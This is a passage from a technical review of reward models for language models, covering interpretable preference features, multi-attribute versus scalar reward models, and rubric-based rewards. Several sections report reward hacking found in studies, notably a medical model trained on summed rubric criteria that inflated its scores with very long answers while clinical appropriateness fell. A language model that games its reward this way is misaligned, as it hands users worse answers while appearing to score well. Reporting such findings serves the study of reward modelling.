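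The named features show that preferences differ between datasets. Jokes and informality raise an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and lower it in HH-RLHF. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold text raise the chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowers it by 31. A developer who pools such datasets trains one reward model on conflicting preferences.

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to correct the LMArena data. In the pairs where it was strongest, one answer typically refused a harmful request and the other complied, and voters had overwhelmingly chosen the one that complied. A reward model trained on the original data scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The researchers reversed the labels of up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained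 a new model, which scored 46.2% on the same questions with no significant loss elsewhere. This is still well below typical reward models, which score above 80%.

The same features can be weighted differently for each person. In Community Alignment, annotators disagreed most about answers written in paragraphs instead of lists. Most disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them. Movva and colleagues fitted a personal weight for this one feature, starting from the average weight and adjusting it with up to 16 of a person's conversations. AUC rose by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it comes from a single feature, which the researchers chose because it is harmless to personalise. When features have names, a developer can adapt the format of answers to each user without also adapting the answers' politics. This is harder with RFM, whose features have no names.

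### Accuracy of reward models built on sparse features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), Zhang, Shi and colleagues put a sparse autoencoder inside a reward model. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a language model's layers, converts their output into autoencoder features, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of those features. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a strong ordinary reward model of nearly twice the size. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, below all the ordinary models in the comparison.

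A weighted sum of features can still be hard to interpret. Under the paper's settings, the largest SARM has about 65,000 features and uses 192 of them for each answer. Some of the feature descriptions are also doubtful. GPT-4o described one feature as relating to communication, privacy and ethical considerations, but one of the texts that activated it was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Zhang and colleagues could still use the features to control the model. When they changed the weight of one safety-related feature, scores for safe answers to safety questions rose, while other scores hardly changed.

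*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds 128 autoencoder directions that are active more often in good answers and 128 that are active more often in bad ones. It then measures how strongly a language model's internal state points along each direction, and trains a small network to turn the 256 measurements into a score. The table compares this method with using the full internal state and with using random directions.

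| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected autoencoder directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Full internal state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

Using sparse features barely reduced accuracy, but it also added little. When Liu and colleagues used the reward models to select training data for a language model, the sparse version gave results 0.3 to 1.2 points better than the full state on all three tests. They attribute this to sparse features changing less when the answers come from a new source.

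Random directions scored within three points of the selected ones on every test, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a model has found the features people use.

### Are the features real units?

Suppose a learner describes flights by the sum and the difference of price and duration instead of by price and duration themselves. Every traveller's reward can stay exactly the same:

| Traveller | Weights on price, duration | Weights on sum, difference |
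|---|---|---|
| Values an hour at $50 | −1, −0.5 | −0.75, −0.25 |
| Values an hour at $200 | −1, −2 | −1.5, 0.5 |
| Cares only about price | −1, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

No traveller's comparisons can help us choose between the two descriptions. The same is true whenever an invertible matrix M turns the features φ into Mφ, because multiplying everyone's weights by the transpose of M's inverse leaves every reward unchanged. RFM's training loss is the same for any such mixture, although Barreto and colleagues suggest that each of RFM's features can be interpreted as a criterion people use.

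Data from many different people solves part of this problem. If travellers' weights vary in two dimensions, their choices can show which two-dimensional family of features matters. Choosing the axes within it takes a further assumption. One option is to assume that people care about few things, which favours the description with the most zero weights (here, price and duration). Another is to assume that the weights vary independently, so that a traveller's weight on price doesn't help predict their weight on duration. If that is true and the weights aren't normally distributed, a method that looks for independent weights can recover the axes from enough people. But real tastes may not be independent, since someone in a hurry is likely to dislike both long flights and stops.

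Sparse autoencoders instead assume that each pair of answers differs in only a few ways. If the features they find are real units, separate training runs should find the same ones. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on the internal states of language models, using between 5 million and 50 million tokens (words or parts of words), and compared the resulting features with those from training on 500 million. A feature counted as reproduced if it had a clear counterpart pointing in nearly the same direction. The table shows the results for two autoencoder designs on the model Gemma-2-2B.

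| Training tokens | Reproduced, BatchTopK design | Reproduced, ReLU design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The autoencoders trained on 25 to 50 million tokens reconstructed their inputs almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, although most of their features were different. Looser matches between features could be misleading. In one pair of moderately similar features, one responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that features converge as data grow, but only by assuming that a single set of features is best, and the mixing argument shows why that assumption needs support.

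This experiment varied the amount of data, but earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, which Ghosh and colleagues cite, found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features. A 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features carry little information and fall within small groups of directions that recur across training runs, even though the individual features within each group vary.

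Movva and colleagues' autoencoders are much smaller, which may make them more stable. When they repeated the training on HH-RLHF from a different starting point, features generally had a close match in the other run. But they matched features by how similar their names were, and they give examples rather than a match rate. All five examples concern refusing or failing to answer, so a feature in one run could easily have a similar name to one in the other. The number of features also depends partly on the limit researchers set. On Community Alignment, a limit of 32 gave 24 distinct features and a limit of 128 gave 72, but across the datasets the higher limit didn't improve predictions.

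A model can predict choices without the right axes, since every mixture of them gives the same rewards. The axes matter when someone reads a feature's weight, changes it, or lets it vary between users. For example, if one feature combines politeness with length, a developer who raises its weight to get politer answers will also get longer ones.

### What raters rewarded and what they value

Even a stable, well-named feature shows only what correlated with people's choices. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. This would be surprising if it reflected the annotators' values, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question.

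This is another case of a missing feature. The annotators probably disliked irrelevant material, but relevance depends on the prompt, and the autoencoder was given only the answers. The effect of irrelevance was therefore attributed to sustainability, much as the effect of stops was attributed to duration. A reward model that learns the same association could penalise answers that discuss sustainability even when the user asked about it. Similarly, annotators in HH-RLHF marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, perhaps because many of those answers were unhelpful. A model trained on their choices may learn to sound certain when it shouldn't.

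Annotators' explanations offer a partial check on the features. For 5,000 pairs in Community Alignment, a language model judged whether the annotator's stated reason matched any of the features active in that pair. It found a match 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features are therefore somewhat related to the reasons people give, but those reasons may be wrong.

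The LMArena votes against refusals are a harder case, because the feature describes the voters' choices correctly. Many voters wanted the harmful content they had asked for. When Movva and colleagues reversed those labels, they replaced the voters' preference with a judgement about safety that wasn't in the votes. The autoencoder found the pairs to which that judgement applied, but one can't tell from the choices alone which of them to treat as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann made the same argument about behaviour in general.

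Some preferences can't be found in a dataset because its answers never differ in the relevant way. Movva and colleagues call the differences that do occur measurable preferences, and a developer can list them before paying for any labels. In PRISM, which sampled answers from 21 language models, the answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote several answers meant to reflect diverse values, the answers differed more in content. To learn how much people value sustainability, a developer could check this list to confirm that the answers differ on sustainability, then collect comparisons on questions where it is relevant.

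## Multi-attribute reward models compared with scalar ones

A developer can choose a few attributes in advance and pay people to rate answers on them, instead of extracting features from comparisons. A multi-attribute reward model learns to predict these ratings. Several research groups have compared such models with scalar ones, but most of their comparisons change the data as well as the type of model.

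### Training on ratings

*HelpSteer* (2023) presents a dataset of answers rated on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected better ratings of the same attributes for 21,362 answers, two for each prompt. At least three annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on every attribute.

The researchers turned a language model into a reward model by adding a linear layer with five outputs, one per attribute, and training it to minimise the squared error of the predicted ratings. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine their rewards only up to an added constant. Ratings fix that constant, so a response with a predicted 4 on one prompt is better than a response with a predicted 2 on another.

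The five scores still have to be combined into one reward. Wang, Dong and colleagues used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, and gave complexity and verbosity no weight. They chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench's prompts, so RewardBench is not an independent test of this formula.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
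|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Agreement between annotators is scored so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose partly because the instructions were clearer and partly because the researchers and their contractor discarded about half of all annotations, including many that disagreed with the rest.

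Helpfulness and correctness are almost the same attribute in these data. The difference between an answer's two ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.43 points. If the differences in helpfulness and correctness between paired answers are as strongly correlated as the ratings themselves, estimating a separate weight for each attribute takes about nine times as many comparisons as if the attributes were unrelated.

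### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights can't suit every prompt. Safety matters a lot when someone asks how to make a weapon, but hardly at all when they ask for help with algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a small network to choose the weights for each prompt. They built their model, ArmoRM, in three steps:

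1. Take an existing scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, freeze it, and fit a linear layer that predicts 19 attributes from its internal representation of an answer.
2. Subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score, so that the corrected scores don't correlate with verbosity in a reference dataset.
3. Train a gating network on ordinary comparisons. It takes in the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1.

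Suppose one answer complies with a request and scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while a refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and 4 for safety. With weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, the first answer gets 3.7 and the refusal gets 1.3. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the refusal ranks higher, with 3.4 against 1.6.

Weights that vary with context can let a vocabulary express anything, but ArmoRM restricts them. Its gating network takes only the prompt as input, so all answers to a prompt get the same weights. No weight is negative, so an answer with higher corrected scores on all 19 attributes than another answer to the same prompt always gets a higher reward. ArmoRM is still harder to inspect than a fixed weighted sum. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, provides only an average direction for ArmoRM's reward as an approximation, because the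 true direction changes from prompt to prompt.

The length correction is cruder than the weights because it applies the same subtraction to every prompt. If longer answers are better for some prompts, the correction still penalises them.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the scalar model it was built from. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions and hard chat questions. The researchers trained the attribute layer on eight datasets and the gating network on ten, but they didn't train a scalar model on the same data, so the extra data could explain much of the improvement.

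### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) removed this confounder. When annotators rated the HelpSteer2 answers, they also said which of the two answers to each prompt was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers could then train both kinds of model on the same prompts and answers, from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

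| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Weighting by preference strength multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" pair counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. With strength included, preferences did about as well as ratings. RewardBench has 2,985 questions, so each score has a sampling error of roughly half a point, and the differences between 92.4, 92.7 and 93.0 could easily be due to chance.

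The most direct test of decomposition compares a model trained only on helpfulness ratings with one trained on helpfulness and four other attributes, keeping the answers, annotators, base model and type of loss the same. The four extra attributes brought no improvement. The helpfulness-only model is in effect a scalar model, since helpfulness is close to an overall judgement. It also needs no weights to combine its scores.

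Training on ratings and then on preferences gave the best result in the table, probably because each contains information the other lacks. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Converting ratings into preferences loses this information, and in early experiments Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that models trained on converted preferences were worse.

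If scores have a fixed meaning, a developer can also use them to select good training examples, by keeping only those with a predicted rating above a threshold. That doesn't work with the researchers' best scalar model, because its scores are meaningful only relative to other answers to the same prompt. Its scores on RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

### A language model as the rater

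In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a program searches for answers that score highly, which RewardBench doesn't show. They had a language model, either GPT-3.5 or the much smaller Flan-T5-XL, score each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 attributes, such as factuality, readability and whether it gives enough detail, so the attributes needed no human ratings. They added the answer's length as a 14th attribute, then used logistic regression to fit a weight for each to people's comparisons. For the scalar model, they trained all of Flan-T5-XL on the same comparisons.

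To measure over-optimisation, they used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained both kinds of model on its choices. They then applied best-of-n selection, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the learned model scores highest. As n grows, the learned score has to rise. If the gold score rises with it, the rank correlation between the two is close to 1.

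| Model | HH-RLHF | SHP (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 weights on Flan-T5's scores | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Scalar model from Flan-T5 | 0.67 | 0.06 |

The attribute model was far more robust in tests with n up to 256. The GPT-3.5 version had correlations of 0.98 or higher, but Go and colleagues tested it only up to n = 16, where over-optimisation is less likely.

The forum post *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, which summarises the work, attributes this robustness partly to the model having very few fitted parameters, so it can't learn many accidental patterns from its training data. That is a good reason to expect less overfitting, but a weaker reason to expect less reward hacking in general. The language model that scores the attributes still has billions of parameters, and an answer can score highly by exploiting its errors, for example with invented details that look factual.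 Best-of-256 selection from a small language model is only a moderate test of such weaknesses.

Go and colleagues also checked whether the selected answers were better by having another language model, Claude 2, compare the answer each reward model ranked highest out of 16 with a randomly chosen one. On HH-RLHF, the selected answer won 74.2% of the time with the Flan-T5 attribute model and 58.8% with the scalar model. On SHP, the figures were 58.0% and 56.4%, a difference well within the error.

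About three-quarters of the gain on HH-RLHF came from asking the language model one general question about helpfulness, not from decomposition. With helpfulness as the only attribute, the win rate was 70.7%. Adding the other attributes raised it by 3.5 points, about the size of the standard error. Go and colleagues suspect that the scalar model had too little data, while the prompted model could draw on its pretraining. A different scalar model with more training data won 82.9% of the time on HH-RLHF, which fits this explanation.

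The fitted weights are also hard to interpret because the attributes overlap. Readability had a weight of +0.18 with GPT-3.5's scores and −0.12 with Flan-T5's. Helpfulness had a weight of only 0.04 with Flan-T5's scores, although helpfulness alone gave most of the full model's performance. Someone who took the Flan-T5 weights as a measure of what people value would wrongly conclude that helpfulness hardly matters.

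### One network with two heads

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model together. Their design, SMORM, puts two linear layers, or heads, on top of one language model. One head learns a single score from comparisons, and the other learns attribute scores from ratings. The training loss is the sum of the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons and the squared error on the ratings, so both kinds of data shape the shared network.

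The main test used prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. The researchers trained reward models on the Skywork80K preference dataset, plus HelpSteer2 ratings of answers that also appeared in it. SMORM therefore had extra labels but no extra texts. The researchers then optimised a 2-billion-parameter language model on prompts from Unified-Feedback and tracked its score from a larger gold model.

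They optimised with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that gradually changes the language model, and with best-of-n selection for n up to 405. Besides SMORM, they tested the average of a scalar model and an attribute model trained separately. Under PPO, this combination resisted reward hacking, and the gold score rose steadily alongside the learned score. In best-of-n selection, however, it did worse than the scalar model alone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues say this was because the attribute model was too inaccurate. SMORM did best with both methods.

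The figures for attribute models of this size support that explanation. On RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, attribute models trained alone were sometimes barely better than chance:

| Base model | Source of ratings | Attribute model alone | Attribute head of SMORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
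| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Some of this weakness may come from how the scores were combined. SMORM's attribute score is the unweighted mean of the attributes, so with HelpSteer2 a point of verbosity counts as much as a point of correctness. Wang, Dong and colleagues had given verbosity no weight. If the separately trained model used the same mean, better weights might have prevented some of the damage in best-of-n selection.

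The scalar head also improved. With Gemma, it scored 72.8 and 71.0 in the two settings, compared with 68.2 and 64.2 for a scalar model trained alone. But in these tests, SMORM was trained on rated answers that the scalar model did not have. The results show that adding ratings to comparisons helps, but not that ratings help more than the same number of extra comparisons.

At run time, a developer can ignore the attribute head. In the hacking tests, SMORM's scalar head alone did about as well as the average of both heads. Attribute ratings can therefore improve a reward model that outputs only one number, by changing the representation it uses to compute that number.

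The evidence on hacking has two limits. The gold model is a scalar model trained on preferences, so the tests can't detect faults that it shares with the models it scores. And when the reward models were built from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral instead of Gemma, the plain scalar model showed no clear hacking on the new prompts. That left less hacking for SMORM to prevent, though it still achieved higher gold scores.

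### What the SMORM theorem assumes

Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the scalar head works so well alone. It puts a floor under the average attribute score r_m of any answer, based on the answer's scalar score r_s:

r_m ≥ c × r_s − ε

They conclude that answers with high scalar scores must also have respectable attribute scores. The theorem assumes that the network's features are bounded and vary in every direction, that training has converged, and that the two heads are positively correlated. The last assumption means that when the attribute head is applied to the average difference between the features of preferred and rejected answers, the resulting scores must add up to at least zero. The attribute head must therefore give preferred answers, on average, at least as high a total score as rejected ones.

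This is plausible when annotators rate helpfulness and correctness, but it can fail when the attributes conflict with the preferences. For example, safety ratings would conflict with the LMArena votes for answers that complied with harmful requests.

Even when the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees little unless ε is small, which it doesn't show. If the features are bounded, so are both scores, and an inequality of this form holds for any two heads once ε is large enough. Suppose c = 0.5 and ε = 2. An answer with a scalar score of 4 then has an attribute score of at least 0, and an answer with a scalar score of 2 has one of at least −1, so the second answer could still have the higher attribute score.

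According to a second theorem, joint training makes both heads more accurate than training either alone, because both datasets carry information about the shared network and using both leaves less uncertainty about it. This holds only if a single setting of the network is right for both tasks. If comparisons and ratings need different representations, sharing one can make either head worse. The experiments are therefore the main evidence for SMORM.

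### Comparisons from 2026

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained the same model design separately on each kind of data. One version gives an answer a single score, and the other gives it a set of attribute scores. Both start from random noise and refine it step by step into their output, repeating this 32 times and averaging the results. Both also use the frozen network of the scalar model that ArmoRM was built from. The researchers averaged performance over six test scores from five benchmarks.

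| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 273,000 comparisons | 65.8 |
| 284,000 answers with attribute ratings | 65.1 |
| 569,000 answers with attribute ratings | 66.2 |

The researchers match the first two rows by number of training examples, and comparisons come out slightly ahead. But each comparison involves two answers, so the fair match for 273,000 comparisons by number of answers is the last row, and there ratings come out slightly ahead. Over ten repeated evaluations, the gap between those two versions averaged less than 0.2 points. The prompts and answers also differ between the datasets, so these figures don't show that either kind of data is better.

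The same benchmarks reverse the ranking of ArmoRM and its scalar parent:

| Benchmark | ArmoRM | Scalar parent |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 66.5 | 62.9 |
| PPE, human preferences | 60.6 | 63.1 |
| PPE, correct answers | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| RMB | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| RM-Bench | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| JudgeBench | 53.2 | 56.6 |
| Average | 62.3 | 64.3 |

Wang, Xiong and colleagues had reported ArmoRM's success on one benchmark. ArmoRM kept its lead on that benchmark's successor but lost on four of the other five tests. One of the four was RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model scores responses by their content rather than their length and style, so ArmoRM's length correction should have helped.

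Wang, He and colleagues also trained the same language model separately with three of the reward models. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was 59.4 before training, 71.5 after training with ArmoRM, 73.6 with the scalar parent and 74.8 with the diffusion model trained on attribute ratings. The two reward models that used attribute data gave the best and worst of the three results. How a model turns the ratings into a reward seems to matter at least as much as having them, though small differences between training runs may be due to chance.

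The best model in the comparison was Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters that averaged 76.9. No attribute model scored within ten points of it. The comparison doesn't hold training data fixed, but it shows that a reward model can lead current benchmarks without attribute scores.

### Data quality, cost and interpretability

Changing the training data can affect performance much more than choosing between attributes and a single score. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on the original HelpSteer data and on HelpSteer2. Both datasets used the same attributes, but the model scored 66.1 on RewardBench with the first and 88.8 with the second. The newer dataset had answers from stronger and more varied models, and at least three annotators per answer instead of one. In a test by Wang, He and colleagues, 240,000 examples from a single source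 with five attributes gave a score of 54.6 on RewardBench 2, while 284,000 examples from several sources with 19 attributes gave 63.9. That difference could come from the wider range of attributes or of texts.

Rating attributes separately doesn't remove disagreement between annotators either. In a version of HelpSteer2 that keeps individual ratings, annotators differed by two or more points on helpfulness for 43% of answers, and on correctness, which might seem more objective, for 42%.

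Rating attributes takes more work than comparing answers. With an average of 3.41 annotators and five attributes, the 21,362 answers in HelpSteer2 needed about 364,000 individual ratings, not counting those for answers the researchers removed. Collecting three to five preferences for each pair of answers would instead take roughly 32,000 to 53,000 judgements. The difference in effort is smaller than the difference in counts, because annotators spend much of their time reading and need to read each answer only once to rate all five attributes. Even so, Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite the shortage of good ratings as the main obstacle to attribute models. Their 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 20,000 rated answers and 80,000 comparisons, matched ArmoRM's RewardBench score of 90.4 in their evaluation, although ArmoRM had used about 16 times as much data.

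Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to how useful a reward model is for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good results, because they also depend on the training setup. A developer therefore can't choose between multi-attribute and scalar models based on a one-point difference in benchmark scores.

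A developer can also partly interpret a scalar model in terms of attributes. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) used GPT-4 to label the texts in HH-RLHF for features such as harmlessness and eloquence, then used regression to estimate how much each feature changed a scalar model's score. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points before the model was trained on HH-RLHF and raised it by 2.09 points afterwards. The analysis also found an unintended reward for eloquence. This kind of analysis can show that a model rewards the wrong feature, but a scalar model, unlike a multi-attribute one, has no separate weight for that feature that the developer can change.

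Attribute ratings have been most useful for supplementing comparisons, particularly for small models on unfamiliar prompts, and for giving developers scores with a fixed meaning. With the same answers and a strong base model, a single score was as accurate as five. Go and colleagues didn't repeat their over-optimisation test with helpfulness alone, so the robustness they found may come more from using a pretrained judge with few fitted parameters than from splitting its judgement into attributes.

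## Rubrics and the rule that combines the scores

Attribute models such as ArmoRM score every answer on the same attributes. A rubric instead lists criteria that are usually written for one prompt, sometimes 30 or more of them. Developers use rubrics mostly for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. In the standard method, a second language model, called the judge, reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The reward is

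(w1 s1 + w2 s2 + ... + wm sm) / (sum of the positive weights)

where si is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wi is the criterion's weight. Criteria for things an answer should avoid have negative weights. Training usually compares several answers to the same prompt and favours those with above-average rewards.

Suppose the parents of a six-week-old baby ask what to do about a fever, and a developer writes four criteria:

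| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parents to get urgent medical care | 5 | Yes | No |
| Lists warning signs | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 2 | No | Yes |
| Advises them to keep feeding the baby | 2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Answer 2 gets the higher reward even though it leaves out the most important advice. Raising the first weight from 5 to 8 would correct the ranking, but in other cases no choice of weights gives the right ranking.

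### When attributes can be added up

Mutual preferential independence is decision analysts' condition for when a sum can represent someone's preferences. Whenever two outcomes differ in some attributes and share the same levels of the others, the person's ranking of the two must not depend on what those shared levels are. For example, a traveller who would pay $200 to avoid a stop on a short flight must also prefer to pay it on a long one.

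If this holds for every group of attributes, and at least three attributes matter, each attribute can be scored separately so that the sum of the scores reproduces the person's ranking. The theorem also needs some technical conditions, such as attributes that vary continuously. With yes-or-no criteria, the condition on groups is still necessary, but when there are five or more criteria, a few rankings satisfy it and can't be written as a sum.

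Medical answers can easily violate the condition. Suppose a rubric scores whether the diagnosis is correct and how persuasively the answer argues for it. A persuasive argument improves an answer with the right diagnosis but makes one with the wrong diagnosis more dangerous. The weight on persuasiveness would have to be positive when the diagnosis is right and negative when it is wrong.

Chen and colleagues define a rubric partly by its division into mutually independent units. The two criteria in this example can be independent in that a judge can check each without the other. But adding their scores requires that the value of meeting one criterion not depend on whether the other is met, and being able to check them separately doesn't guarantee that.

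*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses the problem by replacing the flat list with a graph of relations between criteria. If one criterion is a prerequisite for another, an answer that fails the first gets less credit for meeting the second. A person or a model has to specify these relations for each rubric.

### The case for checking criteria one at a time

One argument for separate verdicts is that the judge's errors partly cancel out. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that the judge's score on each criterion has a random error with standard deviation τ. If the errors are independent and average zero, and the weights α1 to αM add up to 1, the variance of the error in the total is

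τ² × (α1² + α2² + ... + αM²)

With ten equally weighted criteria, the error variance of the total is a tenth of τ², the error variance of each criterion, so a typical error of 0.3 on each criterion produces a typical error of 0.09 in the total. If one criterion has half the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the typical error in the total is 0.16, the same as with 3.6 equally weighted criteria.

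Independence is a strong assumption. If the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of 0.5, the error in the total is 0.22 with ten criteria and can't fall below 0.21 however many are added. Correlated errors are likely when the judge scores all the criteria in one call, as Bhattarai and colleagues' judge does, because a confident tone in the response could inflate every score. Errors that always go in the same direction don't cancel at all. The researchers acknowledge that correlated and systematic errors remain.

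The argument is also based on comparing ten judgements with one, but a developer could ask the judge for an overall score ten times and average the results. This would reduce the error just as much if the errors were independent. Bhattarai and colleagues' training improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over the untrained model on four reasoning benchmarks, but that comparison doesn't show whether separate scores are better than a single one.

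Another argument is that an overall verdict contains little information about any one criterion. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge comparing two stories, with originality as one of K equally weighted criteria. If the judge compares only originality, the log-odds of preferring the first story are β times the difference in originality. If the judge compares the stories as a whole, the log-odds are β times the average difference over all K criteria, so originality has only 1/K of the effect. The information a verdict gives about originality scales with the square of this effect, so with ten criteria it takes about 100 overall verdicts to learn as much about originality as from one verdict on originality alone.

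This calculation assumes that verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, that they aren't close to certain, and that the differences in the other criteria are fixed. It also assumes that the judge is equally sensitive to a difference in average quality and a difference of the same size in originality. If the judge responded to the sum of the differences instead of their average, the factor of 1/K² would disappear. Motwani and colleagues call the analysis informal.

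The advantage also applies only to learning about individual criteria, so separate verdicts are mainly useful for finding out what made one answer better. Under the same assumptions, ten verdicts that each cover one criterion estimate the average difference in quality about as precisely as ten independent overall verdicts.

Motwani and colleagues used separate verdicts in a training method that adds 13 criteria one by one and gives the newest criterion half of the total weight. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The researchers also trained models on single criteria for 200 steps. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined, so clear feedback on one criterion can still lead to reward hacking.

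### Adding up verdicts or judging the whole list

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares two ways of turning the same rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and a formula computes the weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, the judge gets the whole list of criteria, each labeled by importance, and returns a single score.

With explicit aggregation, a developer can see which criteria produced a reward and change their weights. With implicit aggregation, the developer can't do this because nobody specifies how the judge combines the criteria, but the score can reflect interactions between criteria that a sum can't. A judge that has read the whole fever rubric might give answer 2 a low score because it doesn't mention urgent care, even if it meets every other criterion.

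*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested both methods in medicine while keeping the criteria the same. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on medical prompts for 300 steps. They evaluated it on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, using two measures:

- Rubric coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation. These resemble the criteria used in training.
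- Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria written by physicians and kept out of training. They ask, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. Appropriateness also fell for a model with 8 billion parameters, from 62.5 to 29.5.

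A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures. Its agreement with physicians' verdicts was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, so it is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for a physician. Two judges from different model families also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. Where a judge had a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna did so 94% of the time.

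### Changing only the combining rule

The researchers then repeated the training with other ways of combining the criteria. One version divided each list into a few groups, kept the criteria's original wording, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Another version used implicit aggregation. The researchers' own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves.

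| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
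| Sum, with critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost, and judging the list as a whole recovered 10.7. Both also gave higher coverage than summing the scores, so the improvement in appropriateness didn't come from learning less. Shortening the answers by 42% barely changed appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

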